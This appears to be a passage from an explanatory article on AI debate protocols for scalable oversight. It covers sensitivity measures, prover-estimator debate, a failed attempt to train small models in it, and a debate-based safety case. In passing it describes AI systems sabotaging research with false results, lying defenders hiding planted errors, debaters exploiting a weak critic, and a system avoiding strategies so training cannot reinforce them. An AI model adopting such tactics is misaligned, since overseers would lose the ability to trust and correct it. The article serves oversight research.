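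The measure is called fractional block sensitivity, written *ρ*. To calculate it, the critic gives each smaller claim *i* a weight *t*ᵢ of zero or more. For every set of claims that would overturn the conclusion if the defender were wrong about all of them, the weights must add up to at least 1. The smallest total that satisfies this condition is *ρ*:

*ρ* = min Σ *t*ᵢ

The critic then picks claim *i* with probability *t*ᵢ/*ρ*. If the conclusion is false, the critic has at least a 1/*ρ* chance of picking a false claim, even if it doesn't know where the error is. In the example with two-thirds of the papers, *ρ* is 4. In an argument with 1,000 necessary steps, any error overturns the conclusion, so each step needs a weight of 1 and *ρ* is 1,000.

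If *ρ* is below the agreed limit, a critic who says that some step must be wrong has to choose a particular claim. This protects an honest defender, because every claim the critic might choose is true. But a correct argument with 1,000 necessary steps loses as soon as the critic points out how fragile it is. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), which has the critic put probabilities on claims, also rules out some correct but fragile arguments.

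The defender may be able to find a sturdier argument for the same plan. Suppose it says the company could recover any lost order from the old database, from the web servers' logs or from the payment provider. If any one of these would be enough, the conclusion is false only if all three claims are false. Then *ρ* is 1, and the critic can test the argument by choosing any of the three. A defender without such backups may have no sturdy argument, even though its plan would work.

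The critic's chance of finding an error also shrinks with every round. With *ρ* = 4 and five rounds, a lying defender is only guaranteed to lose each debate with probability at least 1/4⁵, or 1 in 1,024. About 2,400 repetitions would raise the chance of catching it at least once to 90%. That is far fewer than the 9.5 billion final claims in a five-level argument with 99 claims at each branch, but still a lot of debates for one migration plan. Repetition also puts an honest defender at risk if the judge can make mistakes. If she wrongly rejects one true final claim in a thousand, and a single loss is enough to reject the plan, a correct plan would fail about 91% of the time.

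*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves that the number of questions for the human judge must grow at least as fast as *ρ* multiplied by itself once per round, if the protocol can use human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers. To do better, a protocol would have to use some further knowledge of how people judge, or exploit the fact that the debaters also have limited computing power.

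## Can the critic be made to put a probability on each doubt?

Prover-estimator debate requires the critic to estimate the probability that each part of an argument is wrong, and penalizes inaccurate estimates. This turns a general objection that some step must be mistaken into a set of probabilities that the defender can contest. In theory, the method protects an honest critic against a lying defender in a very wide range of cases, but protects an honest defender only when a few small errors wouldn't overturn the defender's argument.

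### When the defender writes everything out

An earlier protocol, from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), avoided obfuscated arguments by giving up narrowing. It was designed so that an honest debater could win with realistic computing power. A debater that can solve a problem in *T* steps needs only about *T* log *T* steps to defend the solution, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. Under the 2018 theory, the honest debater might have needed an exponential number of steps.

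As in the circuit protocol, the defender writes out every step and people judge only the one the critic disputes. For a contract drafted by an AI system, the judges would read a few sentences however long the contract was. A critic with forty objections would have to pick the strongest one.

People often disagree, so the defender also has to predict their judgments. In the earlier caffeine review example, it might say there is a 75% chance that a person would find a particular study clearly flawed. If the critic disputes this, a group of people judge the study, and the defender wins if the share who find it flawed is close enough to 75%. The size of the group doesn't depend on the length of the argument, but it can be very large. The 2023 proof uses constants that were chosen for the proof and aren't a recommendation. With them, one dispute takes about 20 million judgments, even when shifting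 every judgment by one percentage point would shift the conclusion by at most one point.

The larger difficulty is that the defender must write an argument that a person could check in full, given enough time. For software, that means documentation detailed enough to answer every plausible criticism in advance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume that the debaters can predict human judgments very accurately, and leave open what happens when people are consistently wrong about some questions.

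### How prover-estimator debate works

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* brings back narrowing, so the defender doesn't have to write everything out. The critic, called the "estimator", only supplies probabilities, and the defender, called the "prover", chooses which claim to dispute. In earlier recursive debates, the critic made that choice.

1. The defender answers a yes-or-no question, and the critic states the probability that the answer is yes.
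2. The defender says whether this probability is too low, too high or about right. It then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The critic assigns a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A program works out what those probabilities imply for the main claim and compares the result with the critic's earlier number. If the number has moved in the direction the defender predicted, the defender gains points. If it has moved the other way, the defender loses points.
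5. The defender picks one subclaim as the main claim of the next round. The critic has already committed to a probability for it.
6. In the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and the program compares the critic's probability with her verdict.

Let *p* be the critic's earlier probability for the claim and *m* the probability that its later numbers imply, or the judge's verdict (1 or 0) in the last round. Let *s* be 1 if the defender said "too low", −1 if it said "too high" and 0 if it said "about right". With *k* rounds still to come, the defender receives on average

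*r*^*k* · *s* · (*m* − *p*)

points and the critic loses the same number. The factor *r* is at most 1, so the stakes usually rise from round to round and are highest when the judge decides. The defender also gets a small opening payment, which is larger the more probability the critic gave to its answer.

### A blanket doubt about three subclaims

Suppose the defender of the sound migration plan says that the switch will lose no orders. It gives three subclaims, all of which must be true: the copying includes every existing order, the new database receives every order placed during the switch, and no web server writes to the old database after the final comparison. There is one round of splitting before the manager decides, and *r* is 1/3, so the opening score is at most 1/9 of a point, the score for the next comparison at most 1/3, and the score for the manager's verdict at most 1.

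The critic wants to say that one of the subclaims is probably wrong, without saying which. It gives the plan a 10% chance of being safe. To stay consistent, it has to spread the other 90% over the subclaims, for example by giving each a 30% chance of being the only false one. Each subclaim is then 70% likely to be true. The defender picks any of them and says 70% is too low. The manager checks it and finds it true, so the defender gains 0.3 points.

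The table shows the defender's average score for several ways of treating the sound plan, assuming the defender plays honestly and the manager judges correctly.

| The critic's probabilities | Opening payment | Comparison | Manager's verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% for the plan and each subclaim | 0.11 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 10% for the plan, 70% for each subclaim | 0.01 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
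| 10% for the plan, 100% for each subclaim | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 10% for the plan and for at least one subclaim | 0.01 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The critic does best by agreeing that the plan is safe. Once it has said 10%, it loses 0.3 points whether it spreads its doubt evenly or drops it in the next round. It loses even more if it strongly doubts particular subclaims, because the defender can choose any of them.

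A flood of objections therefore doesn't help this critic. The defender writes the subclaims, so the critic can't add forty claims of its own. The defender also doesn't have to rebut anything at length, because it can say that the critic's probability is "too low" and the manager then looks at one subclaim.

The critic could flood the debate again by arguing that the three subclaims aren't enough because they ignore time zones, backups, accented names and thirty-seven other matters. The theory assumes that everyone has agreed in advance how subclaims support a conclusion. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* requires that a person can easily verify this support, and a defender who proposes an unacceptable breakdown loses at once. A manager who doesn't know what a database migration involves may not find the support easy to verify.

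The critic can still exploit a mistake that it knows the manager will make. Suppose she always misunderstands the subclaim about the web servers. The critic gives that subclaim 10% and the other two 100%. The defender can gain nothing honestly by choosing either of the other two, and would lose points by defending the one about the servers. The defender ends with 0.01 points, although its plan is sound. The critic has fewer options than in an ordinary debate, because the manager's mistake has to be about one of the defender's own subclaims.

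### When the defender is lying

Suppose that one of the three subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. In ordinary recursive debate, an honest critic would have to guess which one is false, and would pick a true subclaim two times out of three. Here the critic can report what it knows, giving the plan 0% and each subclaim a two-thirds chance of being true.

If the defender picks a subclaim and says "too low", it gains 1/3 of a point when the subclaim is true and loses 2/3 when it is false. The subclaim is twice as likely to be true as false, so on average the defender gains nothing. The critic therefore keeps the defender's total for lying at 0, compared with 0.11 for defending a sound plan, even though it has not found the false step.

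This works only if the defender doesn't know more than the critic. A defender that had planted the error would pick one of the two true subclaims, gain 1/3 of a point every time, and do better than an honest defender. The proof deals with this by letting the critic consult the defender's strategy and use somewhat more computing power. In practice, the debaters would probably have to be copies of the same model or very similar models. In an online discussion of the protocol, one of the researchers acknowledged that a much stronger or very different defender could hide things from the critic.

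### Why small errors must not overturn the argument

The honest defender's protection depends on a property that *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* calls stability. An argument has stability *ρ* if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability

*ρ* · *ε*

of being wrong. This *ρ* is the same number as the sensitivity measure that decides whether a critic can reject a fragile argument in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. The factor *r* in the scoring is 1/*ρ*.

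With three true subclaims, *ρ* depends on how many of them the conclusion needs.

| The conclusion holds if | *ρ* | Defender's guaranteed average score |
|---|---|---|
| All three subclaims are true | 3 | 0.11 |
| Any two are true | 1.5 | 0.44 |
| Any one is true | 1 | 1 |

An argument with 1,000 necessary steps has a *ρ* of 1,000. Suppose the rules still use the scoring for *ρ* = 3. A dishonest critic assigns a probability of 10% to the sound plan and 99.91% to each step. These numbers are consistent, since 1,000 doubts of 0.09% add up to 90%. Whichever step the defender picks, the manager's confirmation adds only 0.0009 points to the defender's score. The defender's total is about 0.012, roughly a tenth of what it would have received from an honest critic. So the critic gains from the same blanket doubt that lost it 0.3 points in the shorter argument.

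Changing the scoring to suit *ρ* = 1,000 would remove that profit, but the guaranteed reward for an honest answer would then be only a millionth of a point, which would be very hard to distinguish from chance during training.

The protocol is sound even when nobody knows how stable the arguments are, because some critic can hold down a liar's average score however fragile the liar's argument is. Completeness requires stability, so a defender who is right but has only a fragile argument can lose. The protocol can't distinguish that defender from a liar with an equally fragile argument, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* designs it to reject both.

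The defender needs to find only one stable argument, and training should reward it for searching for one. A programmer defending a piece of code could supply enough tests to show that the code probably works even if some of them prove little. The defender of the migration plan might show that the company could recover a lost order in several ways, but those ways must be independent. If the web servers' logs and the copy of the old database are on the same disk, one disk failure would destroy both, and the manager may not know to ask whether they are stored together.

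Stable arguments seem more likely in science or law, where people weigh many uncertain pieces of evidence, than in mathematics, where one wrong line can invalidate a proof. One suggestion for future protocols is to have a computer check the mathematical subclaims and to use probabilities for the rest.

### What the main theorem guarantees

The theorem has two halves. Suppose the defender can correctly answer every subclaim that might come up, and its argument has stability *ρ* at every step. Then over *d* rounds of splitting, an honest defender can expect to score at least

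1 / *ρ*^(*d* + 1)

against any critic, however much computing power the critic has. For a lying defender, there is a critic with only moderately more computing power than the defender that keeps the defender's average score below this amount, by a margin that grows with how often it lies. If training reaches the right equilibrium and these conditions hold for nearly all questions, the defender answers nearly all of them correctly. A developer could check the defender's average score against the known threshold to see whether this had happened.

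The two halves of the theorem require different things of the debaters. An honest defender has to know the answer to each subclaim, and an engineer who trusts the plan from long experience may not know them all. An honest critic only has to be suitably uncertain, but this can take a lot of computation. The bound on the critic's size includes a factor of 2^(3*q), where *q* is the number of subclaims at each split. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the theorem is useful only when each claim splits into a few parts.

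The proof also doesn't provide a way to train the critic. It shows that a suitable critic exists and isn't too large by constructing one, repeatedly correcting its probabilities wherever the defender could tell them from the truth. Each correction requires knowing the truth. For training, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* recommends updating the critic several times for each update to the defender, so that the defender always faces a critic that has adapted to it.

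Even then, the guarantee applies only to averages over many questions. It gives the debaters a reason to become honest in training, but the operations manager could still get a wrong verdict on a single plan. The first version of the proof also contained an error in its definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined the project found and corrected the error, and the revised paper appeared in July 2026.

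### Does this settle the problem of obfuscated arguments?

In an online discussion of the original version, a researcher who had worked on the earlier debates between people praised the mathematics but thought the title promised too much. In their view, the result should not much change anyone's opinion about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. A protocol could always stop liars by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty was doing so without also rejecting honest arguments that were long and fragile, and the new protocol still rejects those.

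The same researcher saw two ways the problem might be manageable. First, obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, because they are hard to construct or because honest debaters usually have a compact, stable argument. Perhaps the honest side in the physics debates had used poor tactics and should have relied on more independent lines of evidence. Second, a better protocol might distinguish cases where the debaters would know which part of an argument was flawed, and so be able to accept some long, fragile arguments for correct answers.

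One reply was that the theorem was significant news to most people who knew about obfuscated arguments, because they hadn't realized such arguments could be a problem for completeness alone. The protocol's designers had already said they didn't know whether most questions have stable arguments. They hoped to find out from more debates between people and from sets of questions designed to expose obfuscation, since they thought earlier experiments had been too weak to detect it.

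One proposed set of questions would ask whether a textbook uses a particular theorem to prove another. The debaters would see the textbook's proof but the judge would not, so a liar could offer a different proof that was also correct. The honest side would then have to argue about which proof was more natural for a textbook, and it isn't obvious what would count as independent evidence for that.

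These replies don't dispute the main criticism. Whether the protocol protects honest defenders depends on how often they can find stable arguments, and nobody has measured this.

### An attempt to train the debaters

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, describe what they believe is the first attempt to train language models in prover-estimator debate. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Each debate was about whether one answer was correct. Both debaters began as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model from Meta. Larger commercial models judged the final subclaims by majority vote.

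The critic learned after every batch of debates, and the defender after every fifth batch. The critic's penalty for each subclaim was the Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the judge's verdict. A critic that always gives 50% scores 0.25. The defender received rewards for finding subclaims that the critic had misjudged and for arguments that led to correct answers.

Neither side learned much. The critic's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and its Brier score fluctuated without clear improvement. The defender's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed from the original model's. Versions with three billion and eight billion parameters did little better, although the larger one took four days to complete 120 batches.

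One published debate shows part of the reason. The defender's first subclaim didn't represent the main claim, and its final subclaim had little to do with the first. The critic gave probabilities near 50% throughout, although it could read the passage. When subclaims are incoherent, the judge's verdicts on them are weak evidence about the original answer, so both debaters learn from noise.

Guan and Hou call this a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models learn through gradual updates. They describe the failure as structural, but also say that it doesn't refute the protocol and that small models, shallow debates and limited computing power probably contributed. These limits seem the safer explanation, because the smallest defender received at most 20 updates in a run of 100 batches, which is very little practice at a difficult game. According to the abstract, the debaters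 exploited weaknesses in the critic or settled into uninformative play, but a defender whose behaviour barely changed can't have learned much about exploiting the critic.

The experiment also didn't directly test flooding, and it didn't test obfuscated arguments at all. The critic was rewarded for accurate probabilities, not for defeating the defender, so it had no reason to lie about a correct answer. The experiment does show that a critic may need to be good at estimating probabilities before the debate begins. Guan and Hou suggest first training the critic separately on clear, checked subclaims, then training the defender against a fixed critic, and finally training both together.

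### Choosing a claim without estimating its truth

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* removes the need for such estimates, because its critic picks a subclaim at random without judging which ones are true. This gives stronger guarantees for the same class of stable arguments. Prover-estimator debate guarantees good behaviour on average over many questions, and the honest critic's best strategy depends on what the defender does. Under the newer protocol, each side has an honest strategy that works whatever the other side does, and the guarantee applies to every question separately. A per-question guarantee suits the operations manager better, since she has one plan to approve.

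The drawback is again that the debate must be repeated. For the migration argument with three necessary subclaims, the company would need eight debates to have at least a 95% chance of catching a single false one. If the manager wrongly rejected a true subclaim 2% of the time, and one loss was enough to reject the plan, the company would reject a sound plan about 15% of the time over the eight debates.

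The proof that no protocol can do much better without further knowledge of how people judge holds even if the judge can see the whole tree of claims and has an honest critic to help her. She still can't verify a fragile argument by asking people about only a few individual claims.

An honest defender whose only argument is fragile still loses under the newer protocol. But the critic can't falsely claim that an argument is fragile, because a program can calculate *ρ* from the argument itself.

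Another approach removes the critic, which makes flooding impossible. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies proofs in which a single AI system convinces a judge who can check only a little of its work. An honest defender still needs a robust argument, however. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, one version works when the result would survive errors in a small fraction of the human judgments, which is a special case of low sensitivity. The system must also set out the whole structure of the computation at the start.

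### Using the guarantee in a safety case

In safety engineering, a "safety case" is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* outlines one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. One copy would advise the developers but be unable to run code. Another would work in an offline data centre for perhaps twelve hours, send back something like a research paper, and then be reset.

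The sketch makes four main claims. Training must have brought the debaters close to the best strategies for the game. Those strategies must make the system honest in all but a small share of cases. The share of errors must stay small while people use the system, with the help of continued training. Finally, the system must be used in a setting where a few errors can't cause a disaster.

Prover-estimator debate is meant to support the second claim. Its theorem connects good play with correct answers, even when a liar could hide an error from both debaters. It doesn't show that training will reach good play, which is the first claim and the one Guan and Hou's results bear on. A system might also avoid certain winning strategies so that training can't reinforce them, and the sketch has no established method for ruling this out. The sketch also assumes that people judge the final claims reliably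 enough.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* expects the protocol to return no answer to questions without a stable argument. That is acceptable for the sketch's purpose, since a missing answer can't sabotage anything. The company's error rate would count false results it accepted but not sound results it never received. The sketch acknowledges that the system could meet its safety target and still be of little use if many research questions lacked stable arguments. Its writers did not think in 2025 that anyone could yet make a strong case on this basis.
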